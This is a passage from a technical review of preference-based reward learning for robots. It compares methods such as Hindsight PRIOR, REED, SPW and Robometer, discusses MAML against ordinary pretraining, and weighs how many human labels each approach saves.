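Verma and Metcalf compared Hindsight PRIOR with PEBBLE and three extensions of PEBBLE. SURF adds the reward model's own predicted answers to the training set, RUNE sends the robot toward states whose reward is uncertain, and MRN (Meta-Reward-Net) uses the policy's performance to adjust the reward model. Every method had the same number of queries on a given task, from 400 to 10,000 on Meta-World and either 100 or 1,000 on DeepMind Control, a set of simulated locomotion tasks.

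Each score below is a method's performance divided by that of a policy trained on the true reward, averaged over all of training. A score of 0.66 is therefore not a final success rate. If two methods both end at 100%, the one that gets there sooner scores higher.

| Benchmark | Hindsight PRIOR | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | MRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (six tasks) | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
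| DeepMind Control (three tasks) | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Verma and Metcalf report gains of 20% and 15%, which match a comparison with the average of the four other methods. On Meta-World, Hindsight PRIOR led on all six tasks. Its lead over PEBBLE was smallest on Door Open (0.65 against 0.62) and largest on Sweep Into (0.69 against 0.51). On the locomotion tasks, it beat PEBBLE on the cheetah (0.51 against 0.33), but only roughly matched it on the four-legged walker (0.65 against 0.66) and trailed SURF on the two-legged walker (0.60 against 0.66).

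The Hindsight PRIOR paper also reports that the method reached success rates of at least 80% on Meta-World with as little as half the feedback. Labels and practice accumulate together in these experiments, so a robot that learns faster has also used fewer labels by the time it succeeds. On Door Open, for example, Hindsight PRIOR reached 100% after about 350,000 steps instead of 550,000. This saving is real, but the experiments don't show how well the robot would do if the person stopped giving feedback halfway through and the robot kept practicing.

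Verma and Metcalf also made 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels wrong on Window Open. Hindsight PRIOR outperformed PEBBLE at every error rate, and with 20% errors it beat PEBBLE trained on correct labels. They tested wrong labels only on this task, where Hindsight PRIOR had one of its widest leads with correct labels (0.55 against 0.40).

Performance stayed about the same when segments grew from 50 to 200 steps, a length that would give a human judge more context. Adding SURF to Hindsight PRIOR brought no real benefit.

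### Where the improvement comes from

Any extra loss can help a neural network by restricting what it learns, so Verma and Metcalf tested whether the attention weights mattered. They replaced the attention weights with equal weights, which pull every reward in a segment toward the segment's average. Equal weights did no better than PEBBLE on some tasks and slightly better on others, and they did clearly worse than attention weights.

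They also tried to exaggerate the differences between the attention weights by rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 and then applying a softmax. This always makes the largest weight about 2.7 times the smallest, so it exaggerates the differences between nearly equal weights but reduces those in the example above, where the largest is six times the smallest. Performance hardly changed, which suggests that the ranking of the moments matters more than their exact weights.

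The reward model might also benefit from any information about how the environment works. To test this, Verma and Metcalf replaced redistribution with a bisimulation loss, which trains the reward network to represent two states as similar if they have similar rewards and lead to similar next states. This improved on PEBBLE a little but fell short of Hindsight PRIOR, so learning about the environment seems to explain only part of the gain.

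Other research suggests that this part can be large. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) introduced REED (Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics), which has no importance weights. REED trains a network to encode each state and action as a vector from which a simple layer can predict the encoding of the next state. The reward is a linear function of the same vector. The encoder can therefore learn from every step the robot has taken, while only the final layer depends entirely on labelled segments. Two actions that lead to the same outcome should get similar vectors, so a label for one also helps estimate the reward for the other.

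Metcalf and colleagues tried two versions. The distillation version trains the predicted encoding to point in the same direction as the real one. The contrastive version is trained to pick the real next state out of a set of candidates. The table gives scores on the three locomotion tasks, calculated the same way as for Hindsight PRIOR.

| Task | PEBBLE, 50 labels | Distillation, 50 labels | Contrastive, 50 labels | PEBBLE, 500 labels |
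|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Four-legged walker | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Cheetah | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

Metcalf and colleagues describe this as the same performance with a tenth of the labels. By these figures, the claim fully holds only for the four-legged walker with the distillation version. Still, the gains are large at 50 labels, which one person could provide in a few minutes. As a check, they replaced the prediction task with one that only altered camera images slightly. The substitute task had almost no effect at 50 labels on the two-legged walker, which suggests that the gains came from learning the dynamics.

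The method helped less on the arm tasks. With 2,500 labels, the contrastive version raised the score from 0.37 to 0.49 on Button Press and from 0.15 to 0.21 on Sweep Into. With 10,000 labels, it made no difference on Button Press. The distillation version collapsed on both tasks. Its encoder learned to give every state the same code, which makes the next code trivial to predict. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the collapse to the arm's surroundings, which change so slowly that successive observations are nearly identical.

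It remains unclear whether REED or Hindsight PRIOR is better, because Verma and Metcalf's main comparison used bisimulation as the dynamics-aware method and didn't include REED. The two could work together, since REED determines which states the reward model treats as similar and Hindsight PRIOR determines which moments of a segment get the reward.

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a learned model of the environment to produce clips for queries and to train the policy, so the robot needs much less practice in the real environment. However, this gives the reward model no information about which moments mattered to the person.

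### Does a world model attend to what people care about?

Hindsight PRIOR assumes that the moments a world model needs for its prediction are the ones that influenced the person's answer. But the attention weights show what helps to predict the next state, whereas the answer depends on what the person wants. *RREDCoT*, a 2026 paper on training language models to reason, distinguishes attribution, which identifies what contributed to producing a trajectory, from credit assignment, which identifies what contributed to the reward. Credit assignment therefore requires information about the reward, which Hindsight PRIOR's world model does not have.

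In the drawer example, the grip on the handle may be the best predictor of how the drawer will move. If the importance weights are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the added loss of the correct reward (0, 0, 3) is 4.38, no lower than that of the reward for hovering. The reward (0, 3, 0), for gripping the handle without pulling, has the lowest added loss, 0.18. The weights also stay the same whatever the person wants, so someone who cares about a gentle grip and someone who cares about an open drawer would get the same prior.

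A further problem arises in simulators where the current state and action determine what happens next. A perfect world model could then use only the last step, and its attention would give no information about the rest of the segment. Verma and Metcalf examined this in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and found that the transformer did put weight on earlier states, including the point from which the character jumped toward a rope.

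Verma and Metcalf base their assumption on psychological research suggesting that people attend selectively when they evaluate behaviour. They accept that different people may find different states important, and they leave a comparison with human attention to future work. They expect the attention weights to pick out critical events, the states that sum up what happened, but not to match a person's reward function. They report considerable overlap between such events and the states that mattered for the task in Atari games and Meta-World. This is a reasonable defence of the method as a rough guide, although they based the finding of overlap on inspecting examples rather than measuring it.

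The main experiments can't show whether people judge a segment by the moments the transformer picks out, because all the labels were synthetic. Such labels come from total rewards, which count every step equally. The results do show that the prior helps to recover hand-written reward functions, perhaps because those functions also tend to change at critical events.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) provide some indirect evidence in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*. They trained agents on six Atari games and blurred small parts of the screen to see which ones affected the agents' decisions. They compared these regions with where expert players would look, as predicted by a model trained on eye-tracking data. The correlation was 0.17 before training and 0.32 after. Agents also played better as their attention became more like people's.

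A correlation of 0.32 is modest, and the study concerns parts of an image rather than moments in time. Its participants were playing a game, not judging someone else's behaviour. If the study bears on Hindsight PRIOR at all, it counts slightly against the assumption, because much of the resemblance developed while the agents were learning from rewards, which Hindsight PRIOR's world model never receives.

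Researchers could also measure where people look instead of assuming it. *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning* (2019) reports that using a teacher's gaze improved reward learning from demonstrations. Recording gaze while a person compares two clips would give importance weights specific to that person and task, but it would require an eye tracker.

### Later ways to assign the credit

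A more recent method takes the weights from a demonstration. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compare every step of a labelled segment with the steps of one successful demonstration of the target task. The closer a step is to its nearest match, the more weight it gets. Their method, SPW (Search-Based Preference Weighting), has no added loss. It puts the weights directly into the Bradley-Terry formula, so that a segment's total becomes

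R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_T r_T

With weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, one answer changes the third reward six times as much as the first, instead of changing all four equally.

The policies learned from recorded Meta-World data with 100 or 200 synthetic labels, which is a few-shot budget if the recordings and the demonstration aren't counted. With 200 labels, SPW averaged a 69% success rate over eight tasks, compared with 42% for an ordinary reward model and 56% for the best of the other preference methods. On Sweep Into, a policy that only imitated the demonstration succeeded on 7% of attempts, compared with 58% for SPW with 100 labels.

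Gao and colleagues also tested Hindsight PRIOR's redistribution loss with the weights from the demonstration. The table shows success rates with 200 labels.

| Task | Ordinary reward model | Redistribution loss | Weighted sum (SPW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 23.2% | 36.8% | 74.8% |
| Handle Pull Side | 27.4% | 32.8% | 59.0% |
| Dial Turn | 44.0% | 38.4% | 48.4% |

The redistribution loss brought little or no improvement over an ordinary reward model, while the weighted sum did much better on two of the three tasks. Gao and colleagues think that the added loss conflicts with the cross-entropy loss. This can happen even though the added loss's effects cancel within a single segment, because one network has to produce the rewards for all segments. The experiment didn't use a world model's attention, so it can't show whether that attention is a good source of weights. The results suggest that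 good weights may be more useful in the preference formula than in a separate loss.

Experienced human annotators gave 200 answers on each of two tasks. SPW succeeded 56% of the time on Box Close and 70% on Sweep Into. Preference Transformer, which learns its weights from the answers alone, reached 19% and 39%. Gao and colleagues suggest that a few key states drive human preferences and that SPW finds them. But the annotators compared clips from policies of different skill, so many of the queries may have been easy.

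Measuring importance by similarity to a demonstration also tends to underweight failures. If a person rejects a segment because the robot drops the block, the drop will probably resemble nothing in the demonstration and get a low weight. Hindsight PRIOR doesn't have this bias, because a failure can be as useful as a success for predicting what follows.

Importance can also depend on luck. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a gamble. If the labelled segments that contain a risky action happen to end well more often than others, an ordinary reward model will assign that action too high a reward. The paper proposes learning a reward that depends on what happened later in the segment, then averaging it over all the futures that could have followed, as estimated from unlabelled data. In Hindsight PRIOR, "hindsight" means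 looking back at a segment to divide up the credit, without accounting for other ways the segment might have ended.

*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) applies a world model to credit assignment in ordinary reinforcement learning, without preferences. For each outcome, the model identifies the earlier events that explain it and gives each one a weight between 0 and 1. The algorithm drops the events with the lowest weights, moves reward to the rest, and can repeat the process for the events that explain those. The weights start from a particular outcome rather than from the last state in a segment. With preferences, the difficulty would be knowing which outcome the person was responding to.

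Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue in *PAWS* that there is no need to divide credit among the steps of a segment. They think the trouble arises because the model learns from the totals of whole segments, but the policy then uses the model's values for single steps, which are unreliable. Their method scores each recorded segment as a whole and trains the policy to imitate its actions, with a weight that grows exponentially with the score. If one segment scores 2 points higher than another, for instance, its actions may count about seven times as much. They report better results than established methods on simulated manipulation and locomotion tasks.

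Taranovic and colleagues also object that Hindsight PRIOR needs continued interaction with the environment and much more data. But their own approach gives every action in a good segment the same weight, including the useless ones, and requires the policy to stay close to the recorded behaviour. It suits a robot with a large store of varied recordings, but a robot that has never opened a drawer would have no successful segment to imitate.

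## One large reward model for many tasks, and whether meta-learning is needed

Verma and Metcalf's method and SPW train a new reward model for every task. Other researchers train one large reward model on recordings of many tasks and describe the current task to it in words, such as "open the drawer". They then use it on new tasks without changing its weights. If this works, the person may not have to answer any queries, and nobody needs an objective like MAML's to prepare the model for quick adaptation.

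### Robometer's training data

The clearest example is *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026). The team took Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model pretrained on images and text, and trained it further on 1,059,370 recordings with written instructions. The recordings show 21 kinds of robot, from single arms to humanoids, and people working in kitchens.

Earlier general-purpose reward models learned from progress labels, which give each frame a number between 0 (not started) and 1 (done). A program can label a successful demonstration by raising the number evenly over time. Failed attempts are harder to label. If a robot pulls a drawer halfway out and then lets it slide shut, a person has to choose the number for each frame, so most failed attempts went unused.

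Comparisons avoid this problem, because a successful attempt is better than a failed one whatever score the failed one should get. About 13% of Robometer's recordings come from collections that mix successes and failures. Comparisons also let the model learn from recordings that end at an unpredictable moment, such as the kitchen videos, for which evenly rising progress labels would be wrong.

### The three losses

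Each training example contains an instruction and two recordings, both reduced to eight frames so that length can't give away which is better. The network produces a progress estimate and a success estimate after every frame of the first recording. These depend only on the instruction and the frames so far, so a robot can use them while it is still working. After both recordings, the network produces one more output, its prediction of which recording better fulfils the instruction. Training minimises the sum of three losses with equal weights:

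L = L_prog + L_succ + L_pref

For the progress loss, frame t of a T-frame demonstration has the target t/T, so the fourth of eight frames should get 0.5. The network predicts a probability distribution over ten values between 0 and 1, and the loss is the cross-entropy between this distribution and the target. A target of 0.5 lies midway between two of the ten values, so those two should each get half the probability. When the robot uses the model, the reward is the mean of the predicted distribution.

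The success loss trains the model to predict whether the task is complete. Operators often keep recording after they finish the task, so Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues looked at ten recordings from each source and marked where the task ended, which took about two minutes per source.

The preference loss is the cross-entropy on the comparison. In PEBBLE, every answer directly changes the rewards. Robometer has a separate output for preferences, which can use both recordings at once. Its comparisons change the reward only through the layers that the preference and progress outputs share.

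### Comparisons without new human answers

A program builds the pairs from the existing recordings in three ways:

1. It pairs two attempts at the same task that differ in quality, such as a demonstration and a failure. The better attempt wins.
2. It pairs recordings of two different tasks and picks one of their instructions. If the instruction is to open the drawer, a recording of someone folding a towel loses, and its progress target is 0 at every frame.
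3. It plays part of a successful recording backwards, so that the drawer opens and then closes again. The forward version wins, and the progress targets of the other version fall during the reversed part.

Nobody had to answer queries to produce these labels, but they still depend on human work. People demonstrated the successful attempts, and human evaluators scored the 12,379 recordings from one of the collections. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues also discarded 45% of the recordings from a collection in which a vision-language model had judged success, because the labels or instructions were unreliable.

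### Results on unseen scenes

The main test uses failed, mediocre and successful recordings from six robot setups at three universities. None of the models had these recordings in its training data. The comparison includes three other models:

- RoboReward also fine-tunes a vision-language model, which grades an attempt from 1 to 5. Its training pairs some successful recordings with instructions they don't fulfil, to stand in for failures.
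- ReWiND is a much smaller network. As *Dream2Reward* (2026) describes it, ReWiND learns progress from a few demonstrations and creates failures by rewinding.
- Robo-Dopamine compares an earlier and a later moment and predicts a signed change in progress. A positive change is a share of the distance left, and a negative one is a share of the progress made. At a progress of 0.6, a change of +0.5 therefore leads to 0.8, and −0.5 leads to 0.3.

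Robo-Dopamine is less ready to use than the others because it needs a goal image and fine-tuning on one example of each new task. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues ran it without a goal image, which probably lowered its score.

The first score in the table is the correlation between reward and time in successful recordings. The second is Kendall's τ, computed over pairs of recordings of the same task. It is the share of pairs the model ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.64 means the model ranks 82% of the pairs correctly.

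| Model | Training recordings | Correlation with time | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | 1 million | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Robo-Dopamine (8B) | 100,000 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| RoboReward (4B) | 45,000 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Robometer, RoboReward's data | 45,000 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Robometer, all data | 1 million | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Robometer's method gave a modest advantage on RoboReward's data, and more recordings increased that advantage. ReWiND ranked recordings no better than chance even after training on the same million recordings, and enlarging its network to 500 million weights didn't help. A good part of Robometer's prior must therefore come from the vision-language model, which had learned about drawers and towels before training on any robot data.

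The correlation with time is the weaker of the two tests. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that any score that rises with time will pass it, even if the robot accomplishes nothing. Robometer's ablation illustrates this.

| Training of Robometer | Correlation with time | Kendall's τ | Final reward, success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
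| Progress loss, no failed attempts | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Preference loss added | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Failed attempts added too | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

When the model was trained on progress labels alone, its reward rose steadily in successful recordings but ended almost as high in failed ones. Adding the preference loss fixed much of this even before real failures were added to the training data, using only rewound recordings and recordings of other tasks. Removing rewinding had the largest effect, lowering Kendall's τ from 0.64 to 0.48. Removing the pairs from different tasks lowered it to 0.56, and removing the pairs of different quality lowered it to 0.59.

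Replacing the separate preference output with the Bradley-Terry formula lowered Kendall's τ to 0.33. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues think the separate output works better because it can compare the two recordings directly, while Bradley-Terry scores each one alone and depends on those scores being consistent across batches. This result isn't evidence against using Bradley-Terry in PEBBLE, where all comparisons concern a single task and scores are easier to keep consistent.

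### Learning on robots with the pretrained reward

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues also used Robometer as the reward for learning on a real Franka arm, without human comparisons or fine-tuning of the reward model. The policy was π₀, a general robot policy that, before practice, took a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table in 20% of attempts. After about 45 minutes of practice, its success rate was 85% with Robometer and 55% with RoboReward. On a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then putting the lid on, the success rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward.

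Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, so the first result, 17 successes against 11, could be partly luck. The second, 14 against 4, is much clearer. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot had picked up the wrong object, and that score ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

π₀ could already do the task some of the time in these experiments, which avoided a difficulty that Hejna and Sadigh's robot faced. In a simulated test closer to their setting, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained a smaller version of Robometer on one part of LIBERO, a benchmark of household tasks. They then used it to train new policies from scratch on two tasks from another part, closing a drawer and closing a microwave. The policies learned two to four times as efficiently as with a reward for success alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning could eventually solve both tasks, so the reward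 model reduced the practice needed rather than making learning possible.

Writing the instruction also takes some effort. When Robometer was told only to "make coffee", its progress estimate stalled or fell partway through the task. The estimate rose consistently when the instruction spelled out steps such as inserting the pod and closing the lid.

### Newer models and an independent test

Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *D&A* that even the robot training is unnecessary. They noticed that vision-language models tend to assume the robot is succeeding. When they asked GPT-5.3 to score a video of a robot folding a shirt on the task "unfolding the shirt", the model wrote a program that rewarded any change between frames.

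Their method describes the robot's attempt and scores it in separate steps. A vision-language model first lists the objects involved, then describes what the robot does without being given the instruction. A second call, which receives the instruction and the description but not the video, writes down what success would look like and scores each moment against that. With Gemini 3 Flash, the method matched Robometer and RoboReward on three benchmarks, and with GPT-6 Astra it beat every other method tested. These results suggest that a reward model can improve without new robot data whenever a better vision-language model appears. However, the description covers the complete attempt, so the scores are available only after the robot has finished.

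Other recent models change what the network predicts. ProcVLM writes out the remaining actions before estimating progress, and RynnValue predicts the seconds to completion. Liang, Lin and colleagues counted 114 such methods and tested 27 evaluators, including Robometer and RoboReward, on 1,117 recordings of real robots. The best evaluators ranked complete attempts well enough to pick out the good ones. Their scores for single moments were less reliable and tracked elapsed time more closely than the actual state of the task. RoboReward, for example, filtered finished attempts well but was the worst at detecting when a robot had undone its own progress.

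This is a serious weakness for reinforcement learning, which trains the policy on those single moments. Also, none of the evaluators signalled when the camera couldn't show whether the task was done. Liang, Lin and colleagues also cite an experiment in which training a policy on a fixed learned reward increased both its successes and the number of times it handled the wrong object.

### What a few human answers add

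Robometer's preference output picked the better of two attempts at a task 82.5% of the time on the unseen scenes. A person who answers 90% of queries correctly is only slightly more accurate. But a person's mistakes mostly differ from query to query, while a model that mistakes one object for another will do so every time. Averaging over millions of the model's labels can't remove this error, but a few human answers can reveal it. A person can also express a preference that the instruction leaves out, such as closing the drawer gently.

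*Preference VLM* combines human preference labels with labels from LIV, an older and weaker model that scores how well a single image matches a sentence. LIV labels most pairs of segments by adding up these scores over each segment. LIV itself stays frozen, but the human labels train two small layers on top of it. A separate PEBBLE-style reward model learns from all the labels.

*Preference VLM* uses the probability p that the reward model assigns to LIV's label to decide whether to trust that label. If p is high enough, the program keeps the label, and if p is below 0.001, it reverses the label. It treats labels between these limits as uncertain, and the person answers a random sample of those queries. This directs human effort to the doubtful cases, but if LIV and the reward model make the same mistake, the program keeps the wrong label and the person never checks it.

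Matching PEBBLE took 1,000 answers instead of 2,000. LIV's labels alone didn't produce a useful policy, with or without the filtering, so some answers were necessary. The two small layers also learn to predict the robot's action from successive images. Without this extra task, success rose at first and later declined, because the answers were about early, clumsy behaviour that the robot no longer showed. Hejna and Sadigh reset their reward model to deal with the same shift.

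In two further tests, the small layers started from weights adapted to a similar task. One test went from closing a door to closing a drawer, the other from closing a window to opening it. With this start, 500 answers were enough to match PEBBLE with 2,000. The two goals in the second test are opposites, and cross-task preference alignment cannot determine which one the person wants. Here the instruction specifies the goal, so the earlier answers only have to improve how the model interprets images of the window.

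The same researchers tested a nearly identical method, ROVED, on eight Meta-World tasks in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026). They report that it matched PEBBLE with 50% fewer labels on most tasks and 80% fewer on Drawer Open. They set the budgets by first looking for the smallest number of labels with which PEBBLE succeeded more than half the time, so their ratios depend less on an arbitrary choice than Hejna and Sadigh's. With transfer from a similar task, 2,500 labels did as well as 25,000 in the best case.

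Neither method is few-shot in absolute terms, since both begin with 250 answers, more than Hejna and Sadigh's entire budget of 200 for Window Close or Door Close. A narrow prior, learned from 1.5 million labels on the same simulated arm, seems to have reduced the number of answers needed more than a broad prior from images and text did. But LIV is much weaker than Robometer, so this comparison is only weak evidence of what the best current models could do.

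Robometer's own fine-tuning test used far more data, about 11,000 recordings of robot failures and corrections. Training only a small set of added weights raised Kendall's τ on these tasks from 0.44 to 0.79. The original vision-language model reached only 0.07 after the same fine-tuning. Ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning can therefore adapt a reward model very well when data are plentiful, but Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues didn't test this approach with a few dozen human comparisons.

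The best way to use so few answers isn't obvious. Training Robometer's preference output on them might barely change the progress estimates that serve as rewards. A residual reward model would be a more direct approach. It would keep Robometer fixed as the prior and train a small network to learn the correction from the person's answers.

### How an instruction can replace adaptation

Ordinary pretraining worked for Robometer, but in the experiment by Xu, Ratner and colleagues it did worse than random weights, while MAML did better. The results may differ because their agent had to work out the task from demonstrations, whereas Robometer receives the task as part of its input.

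In the one-weight example, the opening and closing tasks pulled ψ in opposite directions. Suppose the model also receives a number c, which is +1 for "open" and −1 for "close", and the reward is ψ × c times the distance the drawer moves outward. Both tasks now push ψ upward, so ordinary pretraining easily finds a value that works for both. At ψ = 2, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.88 in either task, before the person has answered any queries.

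The conflict returns whenever the instruction leaves something out. If one person wants the drawer opened quickly and another wants it opened gently, both may say "open the drawer", and ordinary pretraining on their answers would produce a compromise between the two. Hejna and Sadigh's tasks had the same problem, since the 25 variations of each task had different hidden goal positions. Their result is compatible with Robometer's because broad pretraining is most useful when the instruction identifies the task, and meta-learning is most useful when it doesn't.

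### Older comparisons of MAML with ordinary training

Research on image recognition had already raised doubts about what MAML's inner step contributes. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu, Raghu and colleagues, 2019) found that most of MAML's benefit comes from starting weights that already compute useful features, rather than from the weights' ability to change quickly. A version that adapted only the last layer to each new task performed about as well as full MAML.

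In the example with two weights, where the reward is w × v times the distance, v is the feature and w is the last layer. With a single w, opening and closing cancel out, but ordinary pretraining could give each task its own w. The w for opening would then rise, the w for closing would fall, and both tasks would push v up. A new task would need only a new w, which a few answers could set. If the features are what matter, this change might provide most of what MAML does without an inner step.

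Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022) made a more direct comparison in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*. They tested image-based policies on video games and simulated robot manipulation, with new tasks that differed substantially from the training tasks. Pretraining on many tasks followed by ordinary fine-tuning did at least as well as meta-reinforcement learning. This weakens the general case for meta-learning, but these policies adapted using rewards from the environment. A reward model adapting to 100 yes-or-no answers has much less information, and in Xu, Ratner and colleagues' work, MAML's advantage was largest with the least data.

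### The missing experiment

None of these studies settles whether Hejna and Sadigh needed MAML. Their Init baseline also started from MAML weights, and Robometer's ablation changed the pretraining loss but had no meta-learned version. A decisive test would keep Hejna and Sadigh's 250 reward functions, 1.5 million labels, network, and query budgets, and change only the pretraining objective.

| Pretraining compared with MAML | What the comparison would show |
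|---|---|
| None (random weights) | How much the earlier data help in total |
| All labels at once, one shared output | Whether MAML's objective beats the simplest alternative |
| All labels at once, one output per task | Whether learning shared features is enough |
| All labels at once, with the task and goal as inputs | Whether describing the task can replace adaptation |

The last version answers a slightly different question, because it has information that the others lack.

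MAML learns its own step sizes during pretraining, so researchers should tune the other versions' step sizes on held-out pretraining tasks. Otherwise MAML could perform better simply because its step sizes were better chosen. Researchers should also test every set of weights with and without the reset after each session.

The budgets should include some well below 100 answers, where any advantage of MAML over ordinary pretraining should be greatest. If the version with one output per task did as well as MAML at 25 or 50 answers, there would be little reason to accept MAML's extra computation and instability. Performance should be measured by how often the trained policy succeeds.

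Researchers could run the same test on a large model such as Robometer. Applying MAML to all of its weights would take a lot of compute, but they could freeze the weights and pretrain only a small output network, once with MAML and once in the ordinary way. The target tasks should include some that a sentence can fully describe, where broad pretraining should have its greatest advantage, and others that depend on an unstated preference, where meta-learning should have its greatest advantage.

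## How many human answers are saved, and at what cost

The 20-fold reduction that Hejna and Sadigh report covers only the queries on the new task. The practical saving also depends on how much effort the pretraining labels take and how well people can answer the queries.

### The labels behind the prior

The 1.5 million labels for the Meta-World pretraining (10 tasks × 25 variations × 6,000 labels) were all synthetic. People would have needed between 1,250 and 2,080 hours to provide them at three to five seconds each, the pace of the contractors in the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues.

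Pretraining happens once, so its labels are shared across every new task the robot learns. Compared with PEBBLE's full query budgets, the method saves 3,800 queries on Window Close, 47,500 on Sweep Into, and about 15,500 on average over the six target tasks. If people had labelled the pretraining data, the robot would need to learn about 97 such tasks before the method saved more answers than it used. That number would be higher if PEBBLE can succeed with smaller budgets.

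Producing synthetic labels mostly takes engineering work. Each pretraining task needs a simulation, a reward function and policies that produce useful behaviour, all of which Meta-World already provides. Someone starting from nothing would have to write ten reward functions for pretraining, which only makes sense if many more tasks will follow. The method also assumes that all tasks share the same states and actions, so a robot with different joints or sensors would probably need its own pretraining.

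Simpler tasks need less preparation. For two of their human tests, Hejna and Sadigh pretrained on random behaviour, without expert policies. In Point Mass, a point has to move to an unknown goal, and in Reacher, a simulated arm has to reach one. Pretraining used 16 other goals for Point Mass and 12 for Reacher, with 4,000 synthetic labels per goal.

Wang and colleagues tested the opposite situation, in which pretraining labels are scarce and come from people. They reran Hejna and Sadigh's method on Meta-World with 100 human labels for each of three source tasks, then another 100 for the target task. It performed poorly throughout. They attribute this to the shortage of source data, and say the original method assumes roughly ten thousand labels. The true figure is 1.5 million, which is 5,000 times the 300 source labels they used.

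The rerun also had fewer tasks, and MAML can learn little about adapting to new tasks from only three. With the original settings, each update would draw 64 of a task's 100 labels, so the model would see the same answers repeatedly and could easily memorise them. The experiment can't separate these causes, and it doesn't show how many labels between 300 and 1.5 million would be enough.

### Earlier tasks without a known reward

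One of the two substitutes Hejna and Sadigh suggest for known rewards is inverse reinforcement learning, which would have people give demonstrations instead of answering queries. Even five demonstrations for each of the 250 variations would total 1,250, and any error in an inferred reward would carry over into thousands of labels.

The other substitute is to compare policies, counting behaviour from a task's own policy as better than behaviour from any other. This takes no human time if the policies already exist, but it can label only pairs with exactly one segment from the task's own policy. In Hejna and Sadigh's data, 15 of every 52 episodes come from the expert policy for that task variation, so about 41% of random pairs qualify. In about half of all pairs, neither segment comes from the expert. The reward model learns from those pairs to tell a near miss from a complete failure, which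 it must do early in a new task, when the robot rarely succeeds.

Some of the labels would also be misleading. Policies for opening and closing a drawer may both begin by reaching for the handle. In the opening task, the rule would mark the opening policy's reach as better, even though the two reaches are equally useful. The reward model would then learn from small, incidental differences between the two policies.

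### Tests with human answers

Hejna and Sadigh tested their few-shot method with human answers on four simulated tasks. One user, an expert who knew preference-based reinforcement learning and both benchmarks, answered all the queries. For each task, the user trained two policies with the few-shot method and two with PEBBLE, all in parallel on one computer.

| Task | Queries per policy | Queries per session | Total time for four policies |
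|---|---|---|---|
| Point Mass | 36 | 6 | About 22 minutes |
| Reacher | 48 | 8 | About 28 minutes |
| Window Close | 64 | 8 | About 45 minutes |
| Door Close | 100 | 10 | About 1 hour |

The times run until the user answered the last query and include waiting while the policies trained. They average 9 to 11 seconds per query. Someone teaching a single policy would answer a quarter as many queries, but might not finish in a quarter of the time, because the policy still has to train between sessions.

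The researchers changed the procedure for human users. Users could skip a query, but skips counted toward the query budget. On the two Meta-World tasks, the program chose the first half of the queries at random instead of by disagreement. It also waited 10,000 steps between sessions instead of 5,000, so that each session would show more of what the current policy had learned.

The few-shot method earned more reward than PEBBLE on Point Mass and Reacher. PEBBLE failed completely on Window Close but did better than expected on Door Close. Overall, the user was fairly accurate and skipped few queries. On the harder tasks, they made fewer mistakes and skipped less often with the few-shot method than with PEBBLE.

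These results show that an expert can teach a simulated robot with 100 queries or fewer, given a suitable prior. They don't measure how many answers the prior saves, because PEBBLE had the same small budgets and nobody trained it with human answers until it succeeded. With two runs per method, chance could also explain some of the differences.

### How accurate the answers must be

Three more users, all familiar with robot learning, repeated the expert's Reacher test, so four people each trained one policy per method with 48 queries. The few-shot method did better for all four. Its performance remained good when at least 75% of the answers agreed with the true reward, and declined below that.

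A threshold based on four users is only a rough guide. Poor performance may also partly cause low accuracy, since a policy that moves aimlessly produces clips that are hard to rank.

Reacher may tolerate so many mistakes because the person has to convey only the goal position. A yes-or-no answer that is right 90% of the time carries at most 0.53 bits, and one that is right 75% of the time carries at most 0.19. At 75% accuracy, 48 answers therefore carry at most about 9 bits, enough to pick out one of 512 goal positions. A manipulation task that requires the person to convey more would probably need more answers or more accurate ones.

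The rule for adapting the reward model probably makes wrong answers more harmful. Hejna and Sadigh keep training until the model predicts 95% of the answers, or 46 out of 48. If 12 answers are wrong, a perfect reward model would predict only 36. To reach 46, the model has to reproduce at least ten of the mistakes, and if it hasn't done so after the first 40 gradient steps, it falls back to ordinary training and continues. A lower target might work better with human answers, but the right setting depends on the error rate, which nobody knows in advance.

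Skipping lets people avoid guessing on queries they can't judge. *Residual Reward Models* instead asked the five volunteers in its human test to avoid ties, so that every query yielded a decision. This produces more labels from the same number of queries, but some of those labels will be guesses.

### Why the most informative queries can be the hardest

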